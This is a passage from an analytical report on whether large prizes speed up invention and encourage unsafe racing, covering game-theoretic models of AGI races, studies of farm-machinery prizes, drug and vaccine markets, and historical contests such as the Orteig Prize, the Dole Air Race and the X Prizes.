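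Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.2. Accelerating alone then gains 18. If *c* is 10, both states accelerate and each expects 60, although each would expect 70 if neither did. If *c* is 25, both can stay at normal speed because neither is tempted to accelerate alone. But adding 30 to the reward for coming first raises the gain from accelerating alone to 27, and the dilemma returns. In this model, a prize can therefore make trust insufficient to prevent a race that it could otherwise have prevented.

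Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and the states earn something from ordinary AI progress. Again assuming that *c* is 10, and that each state chooses one speed for the whole race, a 5% chance of AGI per round makes normal speed stable as long as it earns each state at least 0.42 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, normal speed must earn at least 8 more. Restraint is therefore hardest to maintain when AGI seems close. States that agree to slow down also need a way to check on each other, since a threat to retaliate is useless if nobody can detect cheating.

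In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", asking developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Other leaders of American AI companies soon supported him. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention.

In their model, each company can see its rival's progress and can switch at any time to any speed from a complete stop to full speed. The safety threshold, the highest level of capability that is safe so far, rises steadily at a fraction *g* of full speed. There is no danger while both companies stay within it. Once either exceeds it, a disaster can permanently end both companies' profits.

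Each unit of capability raises a company's own profit by a proportion *α* and lowers its rival's by a smaller proportion, *β*. Slowing from full speed to the pace of safety therefore reduces a company's profit growth by (1 − *g*)*α* if its rival keeps racing. If the rival slows down too, the company gets part of this back and loses only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Whether the companies race depends on how the hazard from racing compares with these two amounts:

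- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and lasting restraint isn't.
- If the hazard is between the two amounts, either can be stable. A company that expects its rival to race will race, and one that expects restraint will hold back.
- If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is stable and all-out racing isn't.

This model has no final prize, but *α*, the reward for each advance, has a similar role. Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.9 once capability passes the safety threshold, with *g* = ½, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1. The two amounts are then 0.5 and 1, so the companies could settle on either racing or restraint. If *α* rises to 3, the amounts become 1 and 1.5, and lasting restraint is no longer stable.

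Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain. If companies see each other's models only on release, one can race in private and keep the lead it has built by the time its rival finds out. When the hazard is in the middle range, restraint lasts only if the lag between development and release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from letting outside evaluators monitor their unreleased models.

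*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about danger, that even a much larger catastrophe would not deter a race. In its model, the risk of catastrophe appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out when they decide when to deploy AGI. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading company can lower the danger by stopping, because the danger depends on how far that company has gone.

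The disagreement is about whether one company's restraint would make the world safer. It could if the company were well ahead. If several rivals were about to build the same system, stopping would achieve much less, so the larger catastrophe would be a weaker reason to stop.

### More money and more firms

Firms also need money before anyone wins the prize. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms.

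The extra resources make catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives if the number of firms is below a critical level, and more likely if it is above. Beyond that level, each firm expects AGI to do it more harm than good but races anyway.

The change at the critical number may come from what a firm expects if it doesn't win straight away. Extra resources bring every firm closer to AGI. If AGI is good for the firms on balance, this makes the rest of the race worth more to each of them, so each can spend more on safety and risk missing an early win. If AGI is bad for them on balance, the rest of the race is worth even less, which makes winning quickly more urgent.

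This result doesn't apply directly to prizes, because the firms have the extra resources whether or not they win. In this model, a few well-funded firms could be both faster and safer, but promising the same money to whichever finishes first would give them a new reason to favour speed.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that dividing a fixed amount of resources among more firms makes a catastrophe more likely, because a larger share of the total goes to speed. In Gan's model, each additional laboratory brings its own computing power, but the chance of catastrophe still rises, from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. It rises because each laboratory takes into account a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from.

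### Does going faster always mean more danger?

In Gan's model, each month of delay adds safety knowledge, which makes every later model less dangerous, but it also adds a month of exposure to models that are already dangerous. At racing speed in the main scenario, the knowledge removes 10.8% of hazard and the exposure adds 2.6%, for a net reduction of about 8.3% (the figures are rounded).

If the takeoff period at full speed lasted only 9 months, the same total danger would fall within half the time, so each month of exposure would be more dangerous. The benefit would be 11.0% and the drawback 6.4%. If safety knowledge didn't improve, delay would increase the danger at every speed, and even a rule common to all laboratories would let them go as fast as they could.

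The case for delay in this model therefore depends on how quickly safety research progresses. In the main scenario, a year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the danger from every later model. Gan derived this figure from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a system of outside risk assessments and government limits would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. He assumed that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would have the same effect, which differs from the group's claim.

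The timing of the delay could matter too. Some safety research may require stronger models, so researchers might learn less from an early delay. Gan's equations allow for this, but in his main scenario safety research is equally productive at every stage.

Slowing capability research also adds less time than it might seem to. Computing power keeps growing in the model, so a laboratory that halves the share it spends on capability research takes 22 months instead of 18. The laboratory makes a large sacrifice to give safety researchers only four more months.

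Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same rate whatever the companies do, so any existing model eventually becomes safe if they wait. Until then, a model beyond the safety threshold stays dangerous. If it is far beyond the threshold, the companies would rather keep racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while still risking disaster. A pause is therefore easier to agree on before dangerous models exist.

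In the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues assume that states accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk, which links speed to danger. They note that states might choose differently if speed and risk were unrelated. The assumption is doubtful when a developer goes faster because it has more money or better ideas, since neither requires it to cut its safety work.

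## Do larger rewards bring inventions sooner?

In most of these models, a larger reward leads developers to put in more effort, which brings the technology sooner. Economists have checked this against records of real inventions, mainly farm machinery, drugs and vaccines. Nobody can observe how long an invention would have taken without the reward, so economists usually count inventions instead. If a field goes from one new drug every two years to one a year, the average wait between new drugs has halved.

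Finding large rewards and many inventions in the same field is weak evidence that the rewards caused the inventions. Sponsors may put money into fields that are already doing well, and a successful drug creates its own market. The better studies therefore look at rewards that changed for reasons unrelated to the research.

### A century of farm prizes

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studies the contests that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. Each year the Society published a list of prizes for particular kinds of machine, and about a year later its engineers tested the entries at a national show. Inventors entered 15,032 inventions and won 1,986 awards, some cash and some medals. Prizes went to the best machines entered by the deadline, although the judges could withhold an award if no machine was good enough.

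Brunt and colleagues sorted the inventions into twelve categories and checked whether a category attracted more entrants in years when the Society offered more money or medals for it. They controlled for lasting differences between categories, good and bad years, and long-term trends. Doubling the prize money in a category was associated with 7% more entrants, and each additional medal was associated with 12% more.

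The number of prizes seems to have mattered more than their size. Doubling the number of cash prizes was associated with 23% more entrants, while raising their average value was associated with slightly fewer. The small amounts help explain this. A cash prize covered only about a third of the price of a single machine, and manufacturers complained in 1848 that even winning didn't repay their expenses. Winners mainly gained the Society's approval, which they could advertise to farmers.

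Established manufacturers felt the competition. One complained in 1856 that somebody would always be looking for an improvement, "and there is no knowing where will be the end to it."

More entrants need not mean more inventions, however, since a manufacturer can enter a machine it was going to build anyway. In 1876 the Society's representative at an exhibition in Philadelphia saw that Cyrus McCormick's American harvesters could bind cut corn automatically. The Society offered a gold medal for such a machine at its 1877 show, but withheld it because no entry, including McCormick's, worked well enough. An improved McCormick machine won in 1878. The medal may have hastened the improvements, but McCormick had built the machine before the Society offered anything.

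Brunt and colleagues measured invention by counting the British patents in each category in the year of the show. They found no clear effect of money or medals over the whole century, but they did find one for 1856 to 1872, when the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed timetable. In those years, doubling the prize money was associated with less than 1% more patents, and a gold medal with 12% to 16% more. The gold medal estimate rose to 23% when they counted only patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, a sign that the invention had some value. That estimate became smaller and statistically uncertain once they accounted for cash prizes offered at the same time.

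They trust the rotation years most because, with a timetable fixed in advance, the Society couldn't favour whichever field was booming. That is a good reason, but if the Society favoured booming fields in other years, the estimates for those years should be too high, and they are close to zero. Inventors may have responded more during the rotation because they had longer to prepare. The Society also aimed some prizes at backward fields, which could hide a real effect. Even so, an effect that appears in 17 years out of a century is only modest evidence that the prizes produced more inventions.

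Some of the extra patents may not reflect extra inventions. Showing a machine in public invited copying, so a contest gave inventors a reason to patent machines they would otherwise have left unpatented. From 1851, the law protected an exhibited invention only if its inventor applied for a patent within six months of the show. But inventors never patented most of the machines they entered, so patent counts could also miss inventions that the prizes encouraged.

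The prizes may also have delayed some inventions, if inventors who knew when their category's turn would come held back their work until then. The Society's own journal complained in 1868 that the public might have to wait two years to hear about an improvement to a machine because it wasn't that machine's year for a trial.

Another British society, the Royal Society of Arts, had less success in attracting valuable inventions. *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand prizes it offered. Unlike the agricultural society, which let inventors have both a patent and a prize, the Royal Society of Arts at first refused to reward patented inventions. Inventors with something valuable to sell therefore typically took the patent and ignored the prizes.

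Khan warns in *Inventing Prizes* that the famous cases people cite in support of prizes, such as the British reward for finding longitude at sea, may be misleading. The experience of the Royal Society of Arts, another of those cases, suggests that a sponsor who makes winners give up commercial rewards will attract mostly inventions with little commercial value.

### How invention responds to a larger market

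Inventors earn far more from sales than from prizes, and economists have better data on sales. They usually report the effect of rewards as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of inventions that follows a 1% change in the reward. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the reward doubles the number of inventions, while 0 means that the reward has no effect on the number.

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, estimated an elasticity for drugs with new active ingredients. They used sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007 to estimate how much each drug would earn over its lifetime. Because a successful new drug can itself enlarge the market, they predicted the size of each market from population, deaths from the relevant diseases and national income. Their average elasticity was 0.23, and other versions of the calculation gave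 values between 0.03 and 0.32.

As a worked example, take a group of diseases for which companies produce 20 new drugs in ten years, or one every six months. If expected revenue doubles, the number of drugs is multiplied by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity:

| Elasticity | New drugs in ten years | Average wait between drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 20.4 | 5.9 months |
| 0.23 | 23.5 | 5.1 months |
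| 0.32 | 25.0 | 4.8 months |
| 1 | 40.0 | 3.0 months |

At the average estimate, twice the money shortens the wait by less than a month.

An elasticity this low also means that most of the extra revenue goes to drugs that companies would have produced without it. A 10% rise in revenue increases the number of drugs by about 2.3%, so if all drugs earn roughly the same amount, that share is about three-quarters. This is why Dubois and colleagues find that one additional drug requires about $2.5 billion in extra lifetime revenue, although developing a drug costs only $800 million to $1 billion. Production and marketing account for much of the difference, since they take about half of a drug's revenue.

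Dubois and colleagues give several reasons why invention grows more slowly than the market. Companies may use up the easiest discoveries, and more companies may duplicate one another's work. Companies may also run larger and more expensive projects when they could earn more. Once several drugs treat the same condition, competition lowers their prices, so each additional drug needs a larger market to pay for itself.

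Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, found a much stronger response. They used the ageing of the American baby boomers, which moved income from the young to the middle-aged and so enlarged the market for drugs that the middle-aged use. For 33 categories of drug, they calculated how large the market would have been between 1970 and 2000 if each age group's spending habits had never changed. When this potential market grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs grew by about 4%.

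Dubois and colleagues doubt Acemoglu and Linn's estimate because it seems to imply that research becomes cheaper as companies do more of it. But much of the gap between the two estimates comes from how each study defines the market. Acemoglu and Linn report that actual spending also grew by about 4% when the potential market grew by 1%, so their elasticity is about 1 when measured against actual spending. That is still about four times the average that Dubois and colleagues found, so even decades of drug data leave a wide range of possible answers.

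Acemoglu and Linn also found that companies respond long before the money arrives. Research on a drug typically begins 10 to 15 years before approval, yet new drugs appeared when their markets grew or up to five years earlier. Companies must therefore have been acting on forecasts of demand 10 to 20 years ahead. Expecting a larger market can be enough to speed up research, and could be even if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

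### What happened when vaccines became more profitable

Demographic change is slow, so it is hard to tell when companies respond to it. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) instead studies three sudden changes in American policy. In 1986 the government set up a fund that protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to cover flu vaccination in full. Officials wanted more people to receive existing vaccines, but the policies also made it more profitable to develop better ones.

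Finkelstein compared trials of the affected vaccines with trials of vaccines for 26 other diseases between 1983 and 1999. Before the policies, companies started about one trial every two years for each affected vaccine. The policies added 1.2 to 1.3 trials a year per vaccine. For hepatitis B and flu, each additional dollar of expected annual revenue led companies to spend about six cents more a year on research.

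The number of new vaccines approved didn't change during the first six years of a policy, but after that it rose by 0.3 to 0.4 a year for each affected vaccine. The rise in trials lasted until the end of the data. Finkelstein takes this as a sign that companies were developing vaccines they would otherwise not have developed, rather than starting planned trials earlier.

The lawsuit fund covered four vaccines, but trials rose sharply for only two of them. Between 1983–86 and 1996–99, trials rose from 0.25 to 2.75 a year for the diphtheria and tetanus vaccine and from 0.5 to 2.25 for the whooping cough vaccine. Trials of the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine stayed at 0.25 a year, and trials of polio vaccines rose only from 0.5 to 0.75. Finkelstein suggests that companies may have only a few products that they can easily and cheaply put into trials. If so, a valuable reward may change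 little where nobody has a promising product ready.

This would also fit some of the evidence on early research, which is mixed. Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal tests or patent applications for the affected vaccines, although those data are less reliable. Acemoglu and Linn found no clear link between drug patents and the size of the American market, but they did find one when they used the combined market of the United States, Europe and Japan.

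China's government negotiates large price cuts on new drugs in return for covering them under public insurance. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, compared drug trials with vaccine trials, which the policy didn't affect, and found that the policy added 0.56 trials per disease per year. Companies apparently expected to gain more from the additional patients than they would lose from the lower prices.

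### More research, or research moved from elsewhere?

A reward can change the direction of research without changing its total speed. If the Society offers a medal for ploughs, an inventor may set aside a half-finished threshing machine to work on a plough. The improved plough then arrives sooner, but the threshing machine is delayed.

Researchers usually compare rewarded fields with unrewarded ones, which can make a shift of effort between fields look like growth. Suppose two diseases have ten trials each, and a new reward for the first leads companies to move two trials to it from the second. The first then has 12 trials and the second has eight. A researcher who uses the second disease as the comparison group would conclude that the reward had added four trials, when it had added none.

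Finkelstein checked for such a transfer and found that trials for the comparison diseases kept rising, with no change in trend when the policies began. That makes a large transfer unlikely, at least among vaccines. Companies could still have moved money from other kinds of medicine, which her data don't include. Acemoglu and Linn compare categories of drug and remove any change that affects all of them equally. They can therefore detect whether companies shift toward more profitable categories, but not whether a larger market for every drug would speed up the industry as a whole.

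Brunt and colleagues followed 705 inventors who entered the farm contests during the rotation years. Of these, 454 entered more than once, and 95 of those changed category. A new prize didn't clearly make people more likely to switch categories, but with so few switchers, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

Inventors who never entered the contests also applied for more patents in the categories the Society rewarded. They couldn't win anything, so Brunt and colleagues suggest that they learned from the prize list which machines were in demand. This is evidence that a prize can attract effort from people who aren't competing for it, so the size of the prize fund is a poor guide to how much work a prize encourages.

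A change in what researchers work on can matter as much as an increase in the total amount of research. If a reward moved AI researchers from safety work to capability work, a study that measured only total research would miss the harm. It would also miss the benefit of a reward that drew researchers away from a more dangerous capability.

### When money turns into higher pay

Total research can't grow much if there are too few researchers to do it. Training a specialist takes years, so companies that all want to expand at once may end up bidding for the same people. Finkelstein accepts that the supply of scientists may respond little to pay in the short run, but she argues that this was a minor obstacle for vaccine trials, which mainly need money and volunteers.

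Suppose an industry raises its total spending on researchers' pay by 20%. If the number of researchers is fixed, each researcher's pay rises by 20% and the amount of research stays the same. If each 1% rise in pay attracts 0.5% more researchers, the industry gets about 6% more researchers, and pay per researcher rises by about 13%. Spending rises by 20% in both cases, so it isn't enough on its own to measure how much faster the work is going.

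Higher pay can still bring inventions sooner by attracting students and people from other fields, though this takes several years. It also lets the company with the most money hire its rivals' best staff, which could change who wins without making the technology arrive sooner.

AI laboratories can also spend money on computing power. A shortage of researchers will matter less if computing power is what limits progress, and less still if AI systems could do some of the researchers' work, as Gan assumes in his model. An estimate from an industry that depends mainly on scarce specialists could therefore be too low for AI.

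### From drugs to AI

Drug companies rarely compete for a reward that only one of them can collect. Dubois and colleagues point out that several drugs for the same condition usually keep selling alongside one another because they suit different patients. The elasticity they estimate therefore measures how companies respond to a larger market, not to the added pressure to be first. The farm contests had winners and losers, but their fixed dates gave no advantage to finishing early, so neither setting resembles a large prize for whoever finishes first.

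Drug and vaccine data also can't show whether money makes developers careless. To sell a vaccine in the United States, a company has to test it on people and then get Food and Drug Administration approval. A larger market therefore leads to more testing, because a company can't collect the reward without it. An AI company that doesn't need approval could save time by skipping a test.

A further problem is that AGI can be invented only once. Economists can estimate an elasticity for drugs because companies have produced hundreds of them under different market conditions, but no such record exists for AGI, so applying an elasticity of 0.23 or 1 to its arrival date would be guesswork.

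The difference between early and late research may be the most useful finding for AI. If AI is like vaccines, a larger reward will speed up work on products that are nearly ready more reliably than it will produce new ideas. That would be discouraging for Knoop and Chollet, who offered their prize because they thought new ideas were missing. Companies would also hurry most in the months before release, when they would normally run their final safety tests.

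## What happened in earlier races for technology prizes?

Studies of farm machinery and drugs count inventions, so they can't show whether inventors took risks to win a reward. Prizes for long flights and space travel offer better evidence, because a careless entrant may crash in public. People died in two such contests, a third ended safely, and nobody claimed the main prize in a fourth.

### The Orteig Prize, 1919 to 1927

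In May 1919 Raymond Orteig, a New York hotel owner, offered $25,000 (about $460,000 in 2025 money) for the first non-stop flight between New York and Paris, in either direction. Any aviator from an Allied country could try, and there was no prize for second place.

When Orteig offered his prize, aircraft couldn't fly the roughly 3,600 miles from New York to Paris. A month later, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop Atlantic crossing, flying about 1,900 miles from Newfoundland to Ireland. Orteig's offer lapsed after five years without a serious attempt, and he renewed it in 1925.

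The first attempt came in September 1926. René Fonck, a French fighter ace, tried to leave New York with a crew of three in a heavily loaded three-engined plane. Its designer, Igor Sikorsky, had wanted to test it further. The plane crashed on take-off and burned, killing two of the crew, though Fonck survived. The following spring, several teams prepared at once:

- On 16 April 1927, Richard Byrd's plane crashed on a test flight, injuring three people.
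- On 26 April, Noel Davis and Stanton Wooster of the US Navy died while testing theirs.
- On 8 May, Charles Nungesser and François Coli left Paris for New York and disappeared. Witnesses last saw them over Ireland.
- On 20 May, Charles Lindbergh left New York alone. He landed in Paris the next day and won the prize.

Six people had died before anyone succeeded.

The prize had attracted no attempts for seven years, so money alone wasn't enough. Engines had improved in the meantime. Lindbergh, Byrd and a third American competitor, Clarence Chamberlin, all used the Wright Whirlwind, which could run for a day and a half without stopping. The version they used dated only from the mid-1920s.

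Chamberlin might have gone first, but in May the owner of his plane, Charles Levine, wanted to take co-pilot Lloyd Bertaud's place, and Bertaud got a court order that kept the plane on the ground. By the time Chamberlin and Levine left New York on 4 June, two weeks after Lindbergh, the prize could no longer be won. They flew past Paris to Eisleben in Germany. Byrd's crew reached Paris at the end of the month, but couldn't land in the fog and came down in the sea off Normandy.

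If Lindbergh had stayed at home, somebody else would probably have made the flight within weeks. What would have happened without Orteig's prize is harder to judge, because both later crews prepared while the money was still available. That summer the US Army flew about 2,400 miles over the Pacific for no prize, which is only two-thirds of the distance from New York to Paris but shows that long ocean flights didn't depend on prize money. The Paris flight probably happened that year because engines had improved, though the prize may have determined the route and brought the flight forward by some months.

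Lindbergh's backers had budgeted about $15,000, so the $25,000 prize more than covered the cost. Other teams spent far more. Advocates of prizes often quote a total of $400,000 for nine teams, 16 times the prize, though some of that money would presumably have gone into long-distance flying anyway.

The race gave Lindbergh a reason to hurry. He took off as soon as the weather forecast improved, after a night without sleep, while Byrd's and Chamberlin's planes were waiting nearby. He also flew without a radio, a navigator or a second engine. Leaving out these precautions saved weight that he could use for fuel, and he reached Paris with some to spare. Fonck had more engines and more crew, and his plane was too heavy to leave the ground. Armstrong and colleagues combine all precautions into a single number in their model, but in a real aircraft one precaution, such as a second engine, can come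 at the expense of another, such as spare fuel.

### The Dole Air Race, August 1927

Four days after Lindbergh landed, the pineapple magnate James Dole offered $25,000 for the first plane to fly from Oakland, California, to Honolulu, about 2,400 miles away, and $10,000 for the second. The planes would start together on 12 August, only 11 weeks after the announcement, so a crew would gain nothing by being ready early but would miss the race if it wasn't ready in time.

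Several crews were still buying or building their planes in the summer. Martin Jensen received his, the *Aloha*, eight days before the race finally began, after his wife had raised $15,000 from backers in Honolulu. The rush to reach Oakland was dangerous. On 10 August, two Navy lieutenants on their way there died when they flew into a cliff in fog. The next day another entrant's plane crashed into San Francisco Bay, but everyone aboard swam ashore. On 12 August, Arthur Rogers died on a test flight.

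The organisers tried to keep unsafe planes out. A Navy lieutenant, Ben Wyatt, gave the navigators written, oral and flying tests, and at most two crews had passed by the eve of the planned start. Each single-engined plane had to carry 15% more fuel than the flight should need, and an official warned that ten of the 15 entries might not meet that requirement. Some contestants objected to any delay, but nine agreed to wait, and the organisers moved the start to 16 August. They disqualified one plane less than an hour before the start because they expected it to run out of fuel 300 miles short of Hawaii.

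Eight planes started:

- Two crashed while taking off, without injuring anyone.
- Two turned back for repairs and took no further part in the race.
- Two disappeared over the Pacific with five people aboard.
- Two reached Hawaii. Arthur Goebel and his navigator, William Davis, won in just over 26 hours, and Jensen and his navigator came second.

One of the planes that disappeared, the *Miss Doran*, had already turned back once. According to Wyatt, its engine was misfiring on four of its nine cylinders when it landed. It took off again about 35 minutes later with its passenger, Mildred Doran, a 22-year-old schoolteacher. The owners of the disqualified plane said that the other missing plane, the *Golden Eagle*, had even less fuel capacity than theirs. They had a grievance, though, and the *Golden Eagle* may have needed less fuel.

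Three days later, the crew of one of the planes that had turned back went to look for the missing fliers and disappeared as well. Ten people died in all, three before the race, five during it and two in the search. Of the 16 people aboard the eight planes that started, seven died within four days.

The two men aboard the *Aloha* also nearly died. Jensen circled for two and a half hours while his navigator worked out where they were, and they landed with five gallons of fuel left. Goebel and Davis had prepared better. Of the four planes that left for Hawaii, only theirs had a radio that could both send and receive, and they carried a spare.

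The entrants included naval officers, wartime aces and Hollywood stunt fliers, so the deaths can't be blamed on amateur pilots alone. But many lacked practice in finding a small group of islands after a day over open water. With more time, they could have practised, tested their planes and fixed their engines.

Of the four contests, this one most clearly connects a prize to skimped precautions. Crews hurried unfinished planes to the start, some resisted a safety delay, and one set off again in a plane that had just failed. This doesn't prove that the money caused the deaths, because glory and publicity also drew people to such flights, and crews could lose both by arriving late. The fixed date may have done more harm than the prize money, since a crew that needed two more weeks couldn't take them and still compete.

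Dole's race didn't achieve much that was new. Two Army officers had already flown from Oakland to Hawaii on 28–29 June, on a flight the Army had planned months before Dole announced his prizes. In July, two civilians, Ernie Smith and Emory Bronte, also reached Hawaii, but ran out of fuel and crash-landed. Dole had ruled out both flights because they didn't follow his rules. Without the prize, the first crossing would have happened at the same time, and the people who died in August might not have attempted it.

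Smith said of the Dole race, "All for $35,000. It isn't worth it." He thought it foolish to attempt the route in planes that couldn't land on water. In 1925 a Navy seaplane had run out of fuel several hundred miles short of Hawaii, and its crew had survived by sailing it for nine days to Kauai.

### The Ansari X Prize, 1996 to 2004

The X Prize Foundation, a non-profit, modelled the Ansari X Prize on Orteig's. In May 1996 it offered $10 million to the first non-government team to fly a reusable crewed spacecraft to a height of 100 km twice within two weeks. The craft had to carry a pilot and the weight of two passengers, and the offer ran until the end of 2004.

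In *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (2011), Luciano Kay, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, examined this contest and two others, one of them the DARPA driving challenges. Kay found that 26 teams from seven countries entered, but only three made any kind of test flight. Two teams scheduled an attempt at the prize, and only the American aircraft company Scaled Composites went through with it. Most teams therefore put little pressure on the leader.

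Scaled Composites won on 4 October 2004 with SpaceShipOne, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had paid for. According to Kay, the company spent about $30 million to win $10 million. He also cites the X Prize Foundation's estimate that the contest led to more than $100 million of research and development. Scientific American quotes a lower estimate of just over $60 million for all the teams.

The difference between the estimates affects how much of the spending can be attributed to the prize. On the lower estimate, Scaled Composites accounted for about half of the total. If Allen would have paid for the spacecraft anyway, the prize added at most about $30 million, or three dollars for each dollar of prize money. The same calculation with the Foundation's figure gives about seven dollars. Neither calculation subtracts what other teams would have spent without the prize, and the Foundation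 had an obvious interest in a high total.

The entrants evidently wanted more than cash. Kay lists reputation, knowledge and future business among their motives. Scaled Composites later signed a $250 million contract to build spacecraft for Virgin Galactic, a space tourism company. The organisers had counted on these other motives. One told Kay that they wanted a prize large enough to interest newcomers but too small to attract established aerospace companies. Kay reports that some experts recommend a prize of only a quarter to a third of the expected cost.

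Prize money can still matter to an individual. Paul MacCready competed for a Kremer Prize for human-powered flight because he wanted to pay off a personal debt, according to notes for a 2009 X Prize workshop published by MIT OpenCourseWare.

Kay's doctoral research also covered the Google Lunar X Prize. His *Technological Innovation and Prize Incentives* draws on interviews, workplace visits, questionnaires and documents. According to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, he concluded that prizes can produce innovation beyond what would have happened anyway, but that the effect depends heavily on who enters and on outside events. He found that the cash mattered less than the other incentives, though it helped promote the contest. He also found that larger incentives and bigger technical gaps made prizes more effective.

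Kay's evidence is more useful for understanding why entrants joined than for judging whether the prize led to work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Entrants can't know what they would have done without a prize, and Kay had no comparable group of rocket builders who weren't offered one. SpaceShipOne's builders wanted cheap, routine access to space and hoped to sell tourist flights, so they had reasons to continue without the prize. They would most likely have made a similar flight somewhat later, since the prize's end-of-2004 deadline gave them a reason to finish by then.

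Nobody died in the contest flights, but during the first, on 29 September 2004, SpaceShipOne began to roll violently as it climbed. It still passed 100 km and landed safely. The company had until 13 October to make the second flight, but made it five days after the first. The company may have rushed, or its engineers may have understood the fault by then, and we can't tell which from the safe landing.

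Entrants faced limits on rushing that the fliers of 1927 hadn't. Those flying from the United States needed permission from the Federal Aviation Administration, and Scaled Composites received the world's first licence for a crewed suborbital rocket flight. Teams also had to announce the date and place of a prize attempt 60 days in advance, so nobody could win by rushing to an unannounced launch.

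The safety record got worse after the prize was won. In 2007 an explosion killed three Scaled Composites workers during a test for SpaceShipTwo, the commercial successor to SpaceShipOne, and in 2014 a pilot died when SpaceShipTwo broke up in flight. These deaths weren't part of the race for the prize, but they show that a count that stops on the day of the award can miss some of the danger in the technology the prize encourages.

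### The Google Lunar X Prize, 2007 to 2018

The next big X Prize, announced in 2007 and sponsored by Google, set a more ambitious goal and offered more money, $30 million in total. The first privately funded team to land a robot on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back high-definition video would receive $20 million. Second place was worth $5 million, and the rest was for bonuses and a diversity award.

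The contest began with more than 30 teams. Its original deadline was the end of 2014, with extra money for a landing by 2012. That proved too soon, so the organisers agreed to extend the deadline to the end of 2017 if at least one team had a confirmed launch contract by the end of 2015, and two teams did. The organisers later moved the deadline to 31 March 2018, by which time five finalists remained and none had launched. They had paid several million dollars for technical milestones, but nobody won the main prizes.

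The lunar prize was larger than the Ansari prize, but the task was larger too. SpaceIL, an Israeli team, eventually spent about $100 million on its lander. A $20 million prize would have covered only a fifth of that, less than the share Kay's experts recommend, whereas the Ansari prize covered about a third of the winner's cost. Teams also had to raise the money before they could win. Kay observed that fund-raising shaped what teams could do, and the X Prize Foundation later said that the lunar teams had raised more than $300 million in total. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, then director of the US Congressional Budget Office, had warned Congress in 2004 that inducement prizes "have to be very large if the objectives sought are risky and expensive," according to Scientific American.

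SpaceIL launched in February 2019, almost a year after the prize had lapsed. Its lander reached lunar orbit but crashed in April while trying to land. Hakuto, a Japanese team, grew into a company, and another finalist, Moon Express, turned to NASA contracts. In February 2024, a commercial lander finally reached the Moon's surface in working order. Intuitive Machines, which hadn't entered the contest, built it under a NASA contract for delivery to the Moon.

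The Google Lunar XPRIZE ended without a winner, but it may have led to a good deal of work that would not otherwise have happened. SpaceIL began as an entrant and would probably not have existed without the contest. Scaled Composites won the Ansari X Prize, but it had good reasons to build a spacecraft anyway. Counting winners is therefore a poor way to measure what a prize adds.

The repeated deadline extensions also reduced the pressure to hurry, because a team that expects another extension has less reason to launch an untested machine. But these landers carried no people, so even a reckless launch would have risked mainly money rather than lives.

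### Comparing the four

All four sponsors rewarded the first to succeed, but the contests differed greatly in how many people died.

| Contest | First prize | Time from offer to result | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orteig | $25,000 | 8 years | 6 |
| Dole | $25,000 | 12 weeks | 10 |
| Ansari | $10 million | 8 years | 0 |
| Google Lunar | $20 million | 10 years, no winner | 0 |

The deaths include those from accidents during preparation and from the search after the Dole race. The contests for the two larger prizes, which were worth far more even after adjusting for inflation, had no deaths. But aircraft in 1927 were much more dangerous than they are now, regulators were weaker, and the lunar contest had no crews. These differences would outweigh any effect of prize size, so the comparison doesn't show that large prizes are safe.

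Time to prepare more plausibly explains the difference between the two contests of 1927. Orteig's competitors could wait until they were ready, at the risk of losing to someone else, while Dole's had to meet a date that most of them weren't ready for. Nobody died pursuing Orteig's prize in its first seven years, because nobody could seriously try for it. Once several teams came within reach of the goal, they rushed despite the open-ended rule.

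The difficulty of the task also seems to have protected people in the Ansari contest. Weak teams couldn't buy a spacecraft, so they never got near a launch, whereas in 1927 they could buy a plane that was almost good enough. If that pattern holds, a prize is most dangerous when poorly prepared entrants can just about attempt the task. Four contests are far too few to establish this, but it would explain why a prize can be on offer for years without harming anyone and then lead to deaths within months.

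Most of the people who died had chosen to compete, so these races are a poor match for a disaster that also harms outsiders, which is when Gan's hazard externality matters most. Teams also shared risks and rewards unevenly. Fonck survived but his two crewmen died, and Mildred Doran died as a passenger. Jensen's navigator took the same risk as Jensen but received $25 of the $10,000 they won.

Self-preservation is also not a reliable safeguard. Pilots had strong reason to avoid a crash, yet several flew in planes that weren't ready. People who would put only others at risk might be even less careful. But record-breaking pilots had chosen an unusually dangerous life, so we may not be able to infer much about company managers from their willingness to take risks.

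Rivalry can also make people take risks without a cash prize. The MIT workshop notes list fear of losing a competition as a motive, and link extraordinary fear to "extraordinary levels of risk-taking". Their example is the Apollo programme, in which the United States was trying to overtake the Soviet Union.

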